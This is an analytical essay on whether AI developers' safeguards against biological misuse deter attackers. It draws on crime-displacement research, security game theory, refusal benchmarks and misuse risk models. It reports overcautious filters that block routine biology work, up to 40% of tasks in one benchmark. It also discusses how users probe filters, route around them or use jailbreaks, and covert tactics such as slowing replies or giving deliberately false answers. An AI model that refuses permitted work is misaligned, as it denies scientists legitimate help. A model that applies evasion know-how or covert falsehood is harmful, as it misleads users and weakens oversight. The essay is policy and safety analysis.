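Car theft gives a cleaner measurement. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied LoJack, a small hidden radio transmitter that lets the police track a stolen car. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, so every car became riskier to steal. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime American cities, every three devices prevented about one theft a year, and that the owners who paid for them got less than a tenth of the benefit. They found little sign that thieves had moved to other places or other crimes. Some of the fall in thefts may have come from the police catching more thieves rather than from deterrence.

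In Mexico, Ford installed the LoJack tracking device in certain new models in some states and publicised it, so thieves could tell which cars were protected. Marco Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that thefts of those models in those states fell by about 48%, but about 18% of the prevented thefts reappeared in states without the device. In the formula, d·r was about 0.18, so about 82% of the reduction was a real gain.

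Crime-prevention measures usually displace only some crime, if any. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting. It found displacement in 26% of the comparisons in which researchers looked for it. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the measure did not cover. When displacement did occur, it usually cancelled only part of the gain. *Displacement* (René Hesseling, 1994), an earlier review of 55 studies, found no displacement in 22 of them and mostly limited displacement in the rest.

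Evaluators mostly look for displaced crime in the surrounding streets, so they can miss a burglar who travels further or takes up fraud. There is also reason to expect AI users to switch more than burglars do, because switching takes less effort. A Mexican car thief had to work in another state, with different police and perhaps different buyers, while a chatbot user only has to open a new browser tab. Users of the platform that sent refused requests to a competitor's model didn't even have to do that.

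One AI company's safeguards could likewise deter people from misusing other companies' models. Someone who reads that OpenAI reports users to the police may assume that every AI company does, and avoid them all. The American car thieves made the same kind of guess when they avoided even cars that had no transmitter.

### A few months, or nothing

Even if everyone switches, the public may still benefit considerably if the substitute is weaker. Its mistakes may set the student back weeks in the laboratory, or he may decide to wait until an open-weight model is as good as the closed one he was afraid to use. Suppose someone like him has a 10% chance each month of losing interest or getting caught. About 34% of such people would drop out within four months, and about 52% within seven.

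The opposing argument is that the student needs only one permissive model. If nine companies have excellent safeguards and a tenth has a capable model with none, the nine companies' safeguards may do very little to stop anyone who knows about the tenth. Open-weight models make this worse over time because each release is permanent. Once a downloadable model is good enough for a particular plan, improving the safeguards on closed models can't keep that level of help from people willing to download it.

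How many people would switch to another model probably depends on why they were put off the first. Someone who fears being reported to the police has a reason to prefer a model that nobody monitors, but someone who has concluded that chatbots are no help in misusing biology has no reason to try another. Deterrence by punishment should therefore push more people to other models than deterrence by denial, though no study has tested this on AI users.

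Whether someone turns to another model also depends on how committed he is. FAR.AI's prediction that attackers will keep trying is about people who have already asked for help and been refused. Someone who never asked, because a vague worry was enough to stop him, is less likely to spend a weekend setting up a model at home. In the first numerical example, the student's attempt was worth only 1.5 more to him than his next best option, so a little extra effort would deter him from using the substitute too. The version of him who is consumed by hatred would download the substitute, but he would probably not have been deterred from using the first model either.

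The pessimistic case is therefore weakest for wavering novices. For skilled people with a fixed plan, d is probably close to 1, and in biology r is probably fairly close to 1 too, given the best open-weight models of late 2026. Scaring such a person away from a closed model delays them by a few months at most, and the company loses its chance to notice them.

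## Is it better to announce safeguards or to hide them?

When a developer announces that it monitors users, some dangerous people give up and others become more careful, so the developer loses the chance to notice them. That is a reason to keep quiet about monitoring.

Suppose 100 people would ask a model for help with a weapon, and a hidden monitor would catch 70 of them and miss 30. If the developer announces the monitor, the people who still ask will disguise their purpose better, and the monitor might catch only half of them. The announcement would then have to deter 40 people to keep the number missed at 30, because the monitor would miss half of the remaining 60. If 20 of those 40 switch to an equally capable model that nobody monitors, 50 people still get help, and the developer would have done better to keep the monitor hidden.

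The choice is easier if the developer announces that it monitors conversations but doesn't explain how. Knowing about the monitoring is enough to frighten people, and only knowing how it works helps them avoid getting caught. OpenAI already does roughly this when it tells users that it may report them to the police but withholds details of its safeguards. It is harder to keep the details of refusals secret, because anyone can find out roughly what a filter blocks by asking it questions. Users don't see what a monitor flags, so its workings can stay secret for longer.

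### When a defender gains by hiding something

Game theorists have studied whether governments should announce or hide how they protect possible terrorist targets. *Reasons for Secrecy and Deception in Homeland‐Security Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2010) collects a defender's possible reasons for secrecy or lying. This work suggests that the defender does best to be open if the attacker already knows what the targets are worth and how well the defences work. Secrecy can help only when the defender knows something the attacker doesn't.

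*Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) extended this to repeated encounters. In each round the defender chooses a defence and then tells the truth about it, lies or says nothing. In the paper's examples, an attacker with very low costs attacks whatever the defender says, and one with very high costs never attacks. Secrecy and lies help the defender only when the attacker's costs are between these extremes. The former biology student is in that middle range when he is wavering, but not when he is consumed by hatred.

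Zhuang and colleagues found that a defender's lie worked only once if the attacker could see the true defence after each round, but that the defender could keep lying if the attacker never saw it. They rarely found cases in which secrecy or lying was the best strategy, and they left the loss of reputation for later research. That loss would matter a great deal to an AI company, since regulators and paying customers would hear the same lie as the attacker.

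A third option is to be deliberately vague. *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a ranger who can guard only one of four pastures against a rhino poacher. If she announced which one, the poacher would go to another. But she can hint in interviews at how her choice of pasture relates to where the rhinos are grazing, so that the poacher thinks he is likely to run into her. In the model, such hints can protect the rhinos far better than silence. Hidden car trackers work on a similar principle.

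The hints work only if the attacker and the defender have some interest in common. If every gain for the attacker were an equal loss for the defender, the attacker could ignore the hints and do just as well as he would without them. A student who fears prison shares an interest with the AI company, since both would prefer no attempt to one that ends in his arrest. Someone who cares only about killing people has much less in common with the company, so vagueness probably affects him less.

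### Calling a bluff

A company could also bluff by claiming to monitor more than it does. *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Tambe and colleagues, 2021) tested bluffs in an online game. Players earned points by hacking one of six computers, while two analysts each watched one. After a player chose a computer, a warning always appeared if an analyst was watching it. The warning also appeared about half the time when nobody was watching, so half of all warnings were false.

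The researchers set this rate so that a player who ignored a warning would gain nothing on average. Perfectly rational players should therefore have backed off at every warning and attacked in only a third of the rounds. Real players attacked in 79% of rounds, compared with 98% in a group that never saw warnings. Telling another group how often the warnings were false made no clear difference.

Cranford and colleagues think that players who ignored a warning and got away with it trusted later warnings less, and that this trust is very hard to win back. But the players had only points and a few cents each to lose, and they learned the result of every attack immediately. The student risks prison, and nobody tells him after each request whether a monitor has noticed it. A bluff might therefore work on him for longer than it did on the players.

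The same delay makes honest warnings look like bluffs. A company that wants people to believe its warnings therefore has to show them some consequences, for instance by publishing how many of its reports led to arrests.

News coverage can also weaken a warning for everyone at once. Anyone who followed the Tumbler Ridge story learned that OpenAI staff had reviewed the future killer's account and decided not to call the police. OpenAI was not bluffing, because it had never promised to report every user it banned.

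Research on international crises suggests how a company could make its warnings more credible. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models states that want to show they would fight. If a state loses little by backing down, it can bluff, so its rivals sometimes test it. An AI company's promise to report dangerous users has the same weakness, because outsiders rarely learn whether the company kept it. Sawada and colleagues suggest that a state should commit in advance, through a law or an automated system, to a rule for which signals it will send. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be a legal duty to report certain conversations, with an outside auditor checking that the company complies. Their model is about war, though, and nobody has tested the idea on chatbot users.

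### Refusing openly or slowing down quietly

When a model openly refuses a request, the user learns that the request isn't allowed. The Frontier Model Forum warns that refusals may drive misuse out of sight and suggests that monitoring could sometimes replace them. The developer could then keep watching a dangerous user without showing him what triggers the filter. But if the model keeps answering, it may give him real help before anyone intervenes.

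Hidden slowing, which the Forum calls throttling or tar pitting, is meant to avoid both problems. A suspicious user wastes time on slow, useless or wrong answers and stays on the platform, where the company can monitor him. The Forum describes the technique as experimental or proposed.

In *Planning Cost-Effective Deceptive Resource Denial in Defense to Cyber-Attacks*, a computer security paper, Rowe writes that delaying suspicious requests gives defenders time to study an attack and may hardly affect legitimate users. But delays can make attackers suspicious, so he thinks it can be better to pretend that something they need is unavailable. A chatbot could similarly claim that a research tool is offline.

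A hidden safeguard fools users for longer when they can't easily check the model's answers. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) extends the usual models with a detector that sometimes exposes the deceiver. In the paper's model, detectors that catch most lies encourage more honesty, although very accurate ones sometimes help the deceiver. A chatbot user can crudely check for deception by asking another company's model the same question, and an expert would also recognise many wrong answers himself. Hidden slowing should therefore work best on novices, who depend on the model most.

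But the system will also misjudge honest scientists. If 100,000 people ask legitimate questions about viruses and the system wrongly suspects 1% of them, it will mislead 1,000 scientists to hinder perhaps 20 attackers. A refusal annoys a scientist, but she knows about it and can complain or use another tool. A false answer could waste months of her work on a vaccine or lead to an accident in her laboratory, and she would not know to appeal. Slow answers do far less damage than false ones, so a developer could reasonably try slowing answers without falsifying them.

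The Frontier Model Forum also lists a more drastic proposal called false learning, in which the developer trains the model on plausible but wrong information about dangerous procedures. The developer would not have to judge who is suspicious, since everyone who asked, including scientists, would get the same wrong answer.

A developer could announce that its model sometimes gives deliberately false answers, without saying when. The student would then doubt every protocol he got, which might well deter him, but biologists would have the same doubts.

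### What open refusals cost biologists

Open refusals also block a lot of honest work. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 routine tasks adapted from published research with 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard, usually in an attached data file. It ran each task three times on 16 combinations of an AI model and the software that lets the model work as an agent.

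The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks, and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, which blocked the task before the model could reason about it. With GPT-5.5, for example, filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model declined only another 4%.

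Combinations that refused more of one set also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the filters respond to words such as "pathogen" rather than to the biology. One of their routine tasks was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, a task similar to antivenom research.

If a company had secretly given false answers wherever its filter blocked GPT-5.5, four in ten of these routine tasks would have produced unreliable results. A biologist who ran ten of them would have had to distrust all ten, because she couldn't have told which results were false.

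Wintermute and colleagues chose routine tasks that often contained alarming words, and they don't claim that a good model should accept all of them, so their benchmark does not show that filters block 40% of biology. They also designed the hazardous tasks to get past simple filters, so the low refusal rates there do not mean that a novice who asked plainly for a weapon would get help. Several of the researchers work for LatchBio, which makes software for biologists and would benefit if models refused less.

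Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, who also work for a company that uses AI in science, found even wider differences. For *RefusalBench* (2026), they wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, changing only the target, from a harmless human protein to a toxin or a protein from a dangerous organism. Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

Refusing more often did not make a model better at telling the versions apart. Grok 4.20 distinguished them best but ranked seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at telling them apart than its predecessors and no better at detecting the dual-use requests. Half of the 18 leading models tended to hedge on dual-use requests and then help anyway, which a simple count of refusals would miss.

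*BioTIER* (2026), a paper on the SecureBio refusal test, reports more encouraging results from 52 models. Most of them answered the large majority of harmless questions, and the paper found that a model can refuse more questions on the most dangerous topics without refusing more biology questions in general. The results probably differ because Wintermute and colleagues deliberately asked about routine work that looks risky.

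Developers that rely on publicly available classifiers may have a harder time telling hazardous work from legitimate work. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* (2026) reports a test of six of them on 33 hazardous and 40 routine tasks from the same benchmark. Llama Guard 4 caught the most hazards, flagging 76% of them, but it also flagged 55% of the legitimate work. Nemotron let through 88% of the legitimate work but caught only 9% of the hazards. Some of the labels were absurd, and one classifier blocked a project on malaria-control mosquitoes as "Sexual Content". Most of these classifiers were not built for specialised biology, so the test is weak evidence about the leading companies' own filters.

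A reputation for refusing harmless questions may make a model seem not worth trying to someone planning an attack, but over-refusal also gives honest people a motive to get around the safeguards. Anthropic has argued that its classifiers block so little that few innocent users want to break them, but this does not hold for biologists whose work the classifiers block every day. The platform that sent its refused requests to a competitor did so to satisfy academic researchers, and as a result Anthropic could no longer see their traffic.

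Trusted-access schemes, such as the one OpenAI built around GPT-Rosalind, are the obvious remedy. Wintermute and colleagues agree that a consumer chatbot and a platform for verified scientists should not have to meet the same standard. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that checking identities adds friction and may exclude legitimate users who want to stay anonymous. A student at a small college may also find it harder than a professor at a famous one to prove that she is a scientist. The two benchmarks that found heavy over-refusal did not test a trusted-access scheme, so they cannot show how much of the lost work one would restore.

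### Publishing weaknesses

Companies and outside researchers regularly publish evidence that safeguards fail. It appears in system cards (the reports that companies release with new models) and in the results of bug bounties and independent tests. How readers react depends on what they already believed.

In Anthropic's challenge, only four people got past all eight questions, after about 50 hours each. That result would discourage someone who thought a jailbreak takes ten minutes, but it would also show someone who thought the filter was unbeatable that it isn't. Nagin found that people who have never offended overestimate the chance of punishment, which suggests that accurate information could embolden novices. But that finding is about getting caught, and novices may just as easily underestimate how hard a filter is to beat.

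Rabinovich and colleagues cite a theoretical case for secrecy, a model by the political scientist Robert Powell in which hiding a target's weakness can be more important than defending it. This argument is more persuasive for a building than for a chatbot, which thousands of people can probe from home. An attacker may still be the first to find a weakness that the company keeps secret. A bug bounty pays people to report flaws privately, so that the company can fix them before anyone publishes them.

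Publishing a working jailbreak helps the student much more than publishing a success rate, because the jailbreak gets him past the filter, while the success rate only shows him roughly how hard that is. Wintermute and colleagues published their results and two example tasks but restricted access to the rest of the benchmark.

Comparisons between companies are riskier in one respect, because they show a determined person which model to try. Someone who wants help with chemistry, for example, could learn from FAR.AI's table to avoid Claude and GPT. But customers and regulators can use the same table to press companies with weaker safeguards to improve, and without outside tests the public would have only each company's word. Nobody seems to have studied whether publishing such comparisons changes how many people attempt misuse. In biology, where the table shows no easy target, publishing probably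 deters more people than it helps.

System cards also risk giving people the idea of using a chatbot to make a weapon. To explain why a safeguard is necessary, a company has to say that its model might help someone do this, and some readers may never have thought of it before.

### The al-Qaeda memo

The best-known evidence that warnings can give people ideas is a message from April 1999. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote it to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief, about a book on chemical and biological weapons. The message was among the files on two computers that the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan. The seller said the computers came from Atif's office.

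According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa\`ida's Anthrax Program*, Zawahiri wrote that the group "only became aware of" such weapons "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying aloud that they were simple to make from easily available materials. He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who appeared on television in November 1997 with a five-pound bag of sugar. Cohen said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population.

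The message is unusually good evidence of its kind because Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague. But he was also arguing for a new project, and a weapon that frightens the enemy is easier to recommend, so he may have exaggerated how much the idea came from American warnings.

Other evidence points to different origins for al-Qaeda's interest. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, dates it to Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Combating Terrorism Center adds that al-Qaeda's organisation already included a committee for weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, and that bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a "religious duty" in 1998. These accounts can be partly reconciled. Al-Qaeda may have wanted powerful weapons in general before American officials drew its attention to germs, and the Tokyo attack was one reason those officials were so worried.

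Al-Qaeda's leaders certainly wanted to kill on a large scale without any prompting from Americans. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes how Zawahiri cancelled a planned attack on the New York subway for "something better". American warnings seem to have influenced his choice of weapon rather than his decision to attack.

The warnings also misled him about the difficulty. Al-Qaeda started its programme in May 1999 with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and the group had to abandon its laboratory after the invasion. Aum's leader, however, came to suspect that similar warnings were a trick. The same publicity can therefore attract one group and make another suspicious, and we can't tell from a single message which reaction is more common.

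Zawahiri was struck by the Americans' claim that these weapons were easy to make, so his message is no evidence that announcing a defence attracts attackers. An AI company can tell users that it blocks and reports attempts to make biological weapons without adding that its model would otherwise make them easy to produce. By late 2026 newspapers have covered that danger so widely that one company's silence would hide very little. But a frightened or boastful description of what its newest model can do might still catch the attention of someone who had been planning to use a bomb.

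## How should deterrence be weighed against technical barriers?

The expected harm from biological misuse in a year is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm that a success would do. If ten people a year try, each has a 0.1% chance of success, and a success would kill a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. A warning that halves the number of attempts would lower this to 5,000, and so would a filter that halves the chance of success. Together they would lower it to 2,500.

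Reducing the number of attempts by a given proportion is worth as much as reducing the chance of success by the same proportion, as long as the people who give up are as dangerous as those who carry on. But the effect on success is much easier to measure. A company can pay skilled testers to attack its filters and record how long they take, but it can't recruit people who secretly want to cause an epidemic and count how many a warning deters.

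Nobody knows how many people would try to misuse biology if there were no safeguards. Righetti counts about eight public incidents involving ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some of the experts he consulted felt strongly that more than ten people a year had such intentions. If estimates for a well-known poison can differ thirtyfold, nobody could tell from the public record whether a deterrent had halved the real number.

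### A safety case measured in time

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose AI model could help novices do large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts a project as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

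The model starts with how long people are willing to keep trying. Clymer and colleagues leave this to expert judgement, but Righetti has published estimates that could be used in the model. He thinks that about 32% of would-be attackers who put in at least a month would still be working after three months, 16% after six months and 8% after a year. He based these estimates on past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters, and checked them against how long people stick to diets and gym memberships.

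The next input is the chance of success after a given amount of work. Experts estimate this separately for people without AI and for people with a model that answers every question.

Finally, the developer measures how much time the safeguards add. It gives testers a set of harmful requests and records how long the testers take to get useful answers. They keep their accounts during the main test, but whenever the system would have banned them, the developer adds the time it would take to open a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

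The expected harm in a year is then

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts, D is the harm from one success, f(t) describes how attackers differ in the time they will spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. For a model with safeguards, Clymer and colleagues shift the success curve to the right:

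p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of requests answered so far, Q is the number of requests a person makes per day with an unguarded model, and E(r) is the extra time spent getting past the safeguards. The labels "pre" and "post" mean before and after the developer adds safeguards. Someone who makes three useful requests a day needs 90 days to make 270. If evading the safeguards takes another 90 days, they need six months to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have reached in three.

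Suppose 100 people each spend at least a month trying. Only those who get far enough can succeed, and each of them has a 10% chance. Getting that far takes a year without AI, three months with an unguarded model and six months with a guarded one.

| Situation | Time needed | People who last that long | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12 months | 8 | 0.8 |
| AI without safeguards | 3 months | 32 | 3.2 |
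| AI with safeguards | 6 months | 16 | 1.6 |

In this example, anyone who can spend three extra months can get past the safeguards. The safeguards still halve the number of successes, because half of the people who would persist for three months would give up before six. Even with safeguards, the model adds 0.8 expected successes to the 0.8 expected without AI.

The published formula for risk without any AI contains a misprint. It uses p_pre, the success curve for the unguarded model, instead of the curve for people without AI. As printed, it gives a risk without AI of 3.2 successes, and releasing the guarded model would seem to prevent 1.6 of them.

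The model captures one kind of discouragement, since people drop out as the work takes longer. But it fixes the number of attempts per year, so it can't represent someone who hears about the safeguards and never starts. It also assumes that AI affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, so a ban counts as a few lost days. The hypothetical developer reports the worst users to the police, but the equations have no term for arrest or the fear of it.

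Clymer and colleagues write that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. A conservative estimate of the number of attempts would be the number expected when people know that a capable model is available. A figure from before AI could be too low, because the model may attract more attempts.

The same issue affects their simulation of a sudden failure, in which a universal jailbreak appears and the developer can't fix it. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, because attackers still need time to do the work. A developer that responds within one month would therefore be fast enough. They assume the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. If the news drew in new attackers, the risk would reach the limit sooner.

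### Letting the number of attempts change

To include deterrence, we can replace the fixed number of attempts with one that depends on what people expect. A simple version is

attempts = a₀ × (s/s₀)ᵉ

where a₀ is the number of attempts if the model had no safeguards, s₀ is the chance of success people would expect in that case, s is the chance they expect with the safeguards in place, and e is how strongly they respond. If e is 0, nobody responds and the number of attempts stays fixed, as in the model by Clymer and colleagues. If e is 1, halving the expected chance of success halves the attempts.

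In the example, the safeguards halve the average chance of success from 3.2% to 1.6%. If nobody knows about them, s stays equal to s₀, all 100 people try, and the expected number of successes is 1.6. If everyone knows and e is 1, only 50 people try, and expected successes fall to 0.8, the same as with no AI at all.

Fear of arrest needs its own term, because a person can believe the model would help and still be afraid to use it. If fear keeps away a share g of the people who would otherwise try, and the police stop a share q of the rest in time, the risk is multiplied by (1 − g)(1 − q). With invented values of 10% for g and 20% for q, the risk falls by 28%.

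These formulas make it easy to count the same people twice. In the example with safeguards, 84 of the 100 attackers give up before six months and would have failed anyway. If a warning deters 50 people, all from those 84, the expected successes stay at 1.6. If the 50 are typical of the whole group, the expected successes fall to 0.8.

The real effect is probably somewhere in between, since the people who are easiest to deter are likely to be those who would have quit early anyway. The median answers in Righetti's survey imply that, among science graduates working without AI, the roughly 15% of attackers willing to spend at least six months would account for about 85% of the successes in making a virus. Deterring an impatient novice therefore does little good when the work takes a year. It would do much more good if an AI model cut the work to a few weeks, because impatient people could then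 succeed.

### Six numbers for lone attackers

Righetti's own model allows the number of attempts to rise when AI becomes more helpful. It covers individuals and very small groups who want to cause an epidemic, and multiplies six quantities:

A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with the education and money to try, and L is the share who could make a virus in a laboratory. O is the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it, R is the share who would actually try in a given year, E is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. (The letters are Righetti's, and only D means the same as in the formulas above.)

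He estimates the risk first without further help from AI, and then with a future system that can coach people through the laboratory work and help them plan. The second estimate assumes the system has no safeguards. Where AI changes a value, the table gives both values.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
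| Could make a virus (L) | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

In both cases E is 20% and D is 2.5 million deaths. The former biology student belongs in the middle column.

Righetti labels O in his summary tables as the share of people who would be "caught or otherwise stopped", but in the text he defines it as the share who succeed. The text is almost certainly right. If O is the success rate, the central values imply that about 124,000 people could make a virus today, which is closer to Righetti's own total of 89,000 than the roughly 306,000 implied by the label.

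Righetti leaves the attempt rate unchanged for PhDs but doubles it for graduates and everyone else, because he thinks more people might be willing to try if they knew AI greatly improved their chances. His assumptions let us compare a deterrent that only cancels the rise in attempts with a barrier that only cancels the rise in skill.

| Situation | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| No further help from AI | 0.16% |
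| AI help without safeguards | 1.14% |
| AI help, with the old attempt rates restored | 0.69% |
| AI help, with the old skill rates restored | 0.20% |

Restoring the old attempt rates removes about 46% of the risk that AI adds, and restoring the old skill rates removes about 96%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because part of the added risk exists only when more people try and those people are also more skilled, so either measure removes it.

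The barrier does better in this comparison mainly because Righetti assumes that AI makes graduates eleven times as likely to succeed but only twice as likely to try. The comparison also understates what deterrence could do, because someone who is afraid to ask the model and goes ahead without it also loses the extra skill. If fear kept half of each group away from every helpful model, and these people tried and succeeded at their pre-AI rates, the annual risk would fall from 1.14% to about 0.65%. If they gave up completely, it would fall to 0.57%.

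Righetti's figures also imply a value for e, the strength of people's response. For graduates, an elevenfold rise in the chance of success goes with a doubling of attempts, which makes e about 0.3. The figures for everyone else give nearly the same value, and those for PhDs give 0. With e at 0.3, halving the expected chance of success in the earlier example would reduce attempts by 19%, which would lower the expected successes from 1.6 to 1.3. On these assumptions, deterrence is useful but much less important than the barrier itself. The 19% is a guess, however, because it depends on Righetti's guess that attempts would double.

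My multiplications give slightly different results from his published estimates of 0.15% and 1.05%.

Righetti's figures are medians from many random simulations in which every quantity varies within a range, so they differ from the result of multiplying the central values. The difference is larger for deaths. Multiplying the central values gives about 4,100 expected deaths a year without further AI help, while his headline figure is 2,000. The main reason is that the central value used for deaths in an epidemic, 2.5 million, is close to the average of his range, which runs from 100,000 to 10 million. The median is nearer 1 million, because a few enormous epidemics pull the average up. This doesn't affect the relative value of restoring attempts or skill, because E and D are the same in every row of the comparison.

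Righetti estimates that between 0.1% and 4% of graduates could make a virus without AI, a fortyfold range. His range for how many of them would try is a hundredfold. Laboratory trials can narrow the first range. He expects the attempt rate to be harder to estimate than the other quantities, although governments may have private information about it.

He also found that the two factors reinforce each other. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year if only the skill of graduates rose, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rose, to one per million. When both rose, expected deaths exceeded 100,000. A safeguard that keeps either factor low therefore limits the damage if the other rises.

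### What forecasters expected

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a July 2025 study by Bridget Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts and 22 people with excellent forecasting records. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a difficult test, and fell back to 0.4% if AI models had safeguards and the law required synthesis screening.

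So the experts thought AI safeguards and synthesis screening together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This forecast is optimistic about the combined measures, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI safeguards or separate attackers who fail from people who never try. It is not independent of Righetti's estimates, because he used the same survey to choose several of his values. Individual experts' answers to some of the underlying questions differed by factors of a thousand or more.

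### What developers count

Developers' risk arguments rely almost entirely on technical barriers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the catastrophic risk from the company's models helping people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The argument depends mainly on the claims that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and that jailbreaks good enough to get them are rare.

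The evidence for the second claim was fairly good. Since May 2025, Anthropic had not learned of any public universal jailbreak for its upgraded classifiers, although more than 100 outside testers a month were looking for weaknesses, with rewards of up to $45,000. Testers privately found some jailbreaks, and Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped.

Technical barriers can add to deterrence by making an attack take longer, so that more attackers give up. Anthropic had earlier predicted that a good public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If such days came at random, someone who needed help on 60 separate days would have to keep trying for 300 to 600 days. Righetti's rule of thumb is that about half of attackers persist through each doubling of time. By that rule, roughly half would last two months, but only 5% to 10% would last 300 to 600 days.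 The argument is much weaker if one long session is enough to produce a usable plan, which Anthropic acknowledges it can't confidently rule out.

Anthropic gives deterrence almost no credit. Its clearest reference to an attacker's risk of detection, as in its 2025 report, is about buying a jailbreak on the black market. It plans to track the number of potential attackers but doesn't argue that its safeguards reduce that number.

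The company had also given lower priority to the slower classifiers that search past conversations for jailbreaks, because they hadn't produced enough useful leads. That may be sensible for blocking attacks, but it weakens deterrence by punishment, since a warning about monitoring is true partly because of these later searches.

In August Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractor chats for almost a year. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, about 50,000 people took part in these chats, and the filters were off because the traffic was labeled as internal use. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the company downgraded its February verdict as a result. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the new risk rating was still no higher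 than "low".

The gap shows that a developer can also be wrong about a technical barrier, even though barriers are easier to test than deterrence. It probably weakened deterrence very little, because people outside the company had no reason to know about it. Deterrence may therefore have been more reliable than the barrier in this case.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) estimates how likely attempts are for a different danger, in which well-resourced groups make new weapons worse than COVID-19. According to thezvi, the report gives each group a 1% to 10% chance of trying, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. The overall estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches these figures if there are ten such groups.

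thezvi objects that groups would be much more likely to try if they expected to succeed often, and that the chance of success should itself depend on how much AI helps. Both points are reasons to let attempts vary with safeguards. If AI raised each group's chance of success from 1% to 10% and this doubled the chance of an attempt, the risk would rise twentyfold rather than tenfold. A safeguard that the groups knew about could prevent both increases.

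OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has no test that counts people who decide not to attempt misuse. Leaving deterrence out is a reasonable precaution when deciding whether to release a model, because a company that claimed its warnings halved the number of attackers would have no data to support the claim.

### The most capable attackers

The main objection to giving deterrence much weight is that it works best on the people least likely to succeed. Suppose 1,000 people want to make a biological weapon, of whom 980 are novices and 20 are experts. An unguarded AI model raises each novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.5%, and each expert's from 20% to 25%.

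Half of the novices give up when they see a warning, but none of the experts do. A technical barrier removes 80% of the help AI gives the novices and 20% of the help it gives the experts, who are better at getting around the barrier.

| Situation | Expected successes by novices | Expected successes by experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| AI without safeguards | 4.9 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
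| Warning only | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Barrier only | 1.1 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Warning and barrier | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

The warning deters 49% of all attackers but prevents only about 25% of successful attacks. A company that judged the warning by the number of attackers deterred would overstate its benefit by a factor of two. If an expert's weapon also killed ten times as many people as a novice's, the warning would reduce expected deaths by only about 4%.

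However, the barrier is also weakest against the experts, mainly because they hardly need the model. It prevents only 0.2 of their 5 expected successes, and if the experts were deadlier, it would reduce expected deaths by only about 11%. Even perfect safeguards would not prevent the 4 successes that the experts could achieve without AI, so those should not count against deterrence alone.

In Righetti's central values, biology PhDs account for about 74% of the expected attacks without further AI help, but only about 12% of the attacks that AI adds. Nearly all the rest of the increase comes from people with less training, whom a refusal or a warning is most likely to deter. The objection is therefore stronger against deterrence as a defence against bioterrorism in general than against deterrence as a way to limit the extra danger from AI.

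Some experts, such as laboratory scientists with a career to lose, may even be easier to deter than to block.

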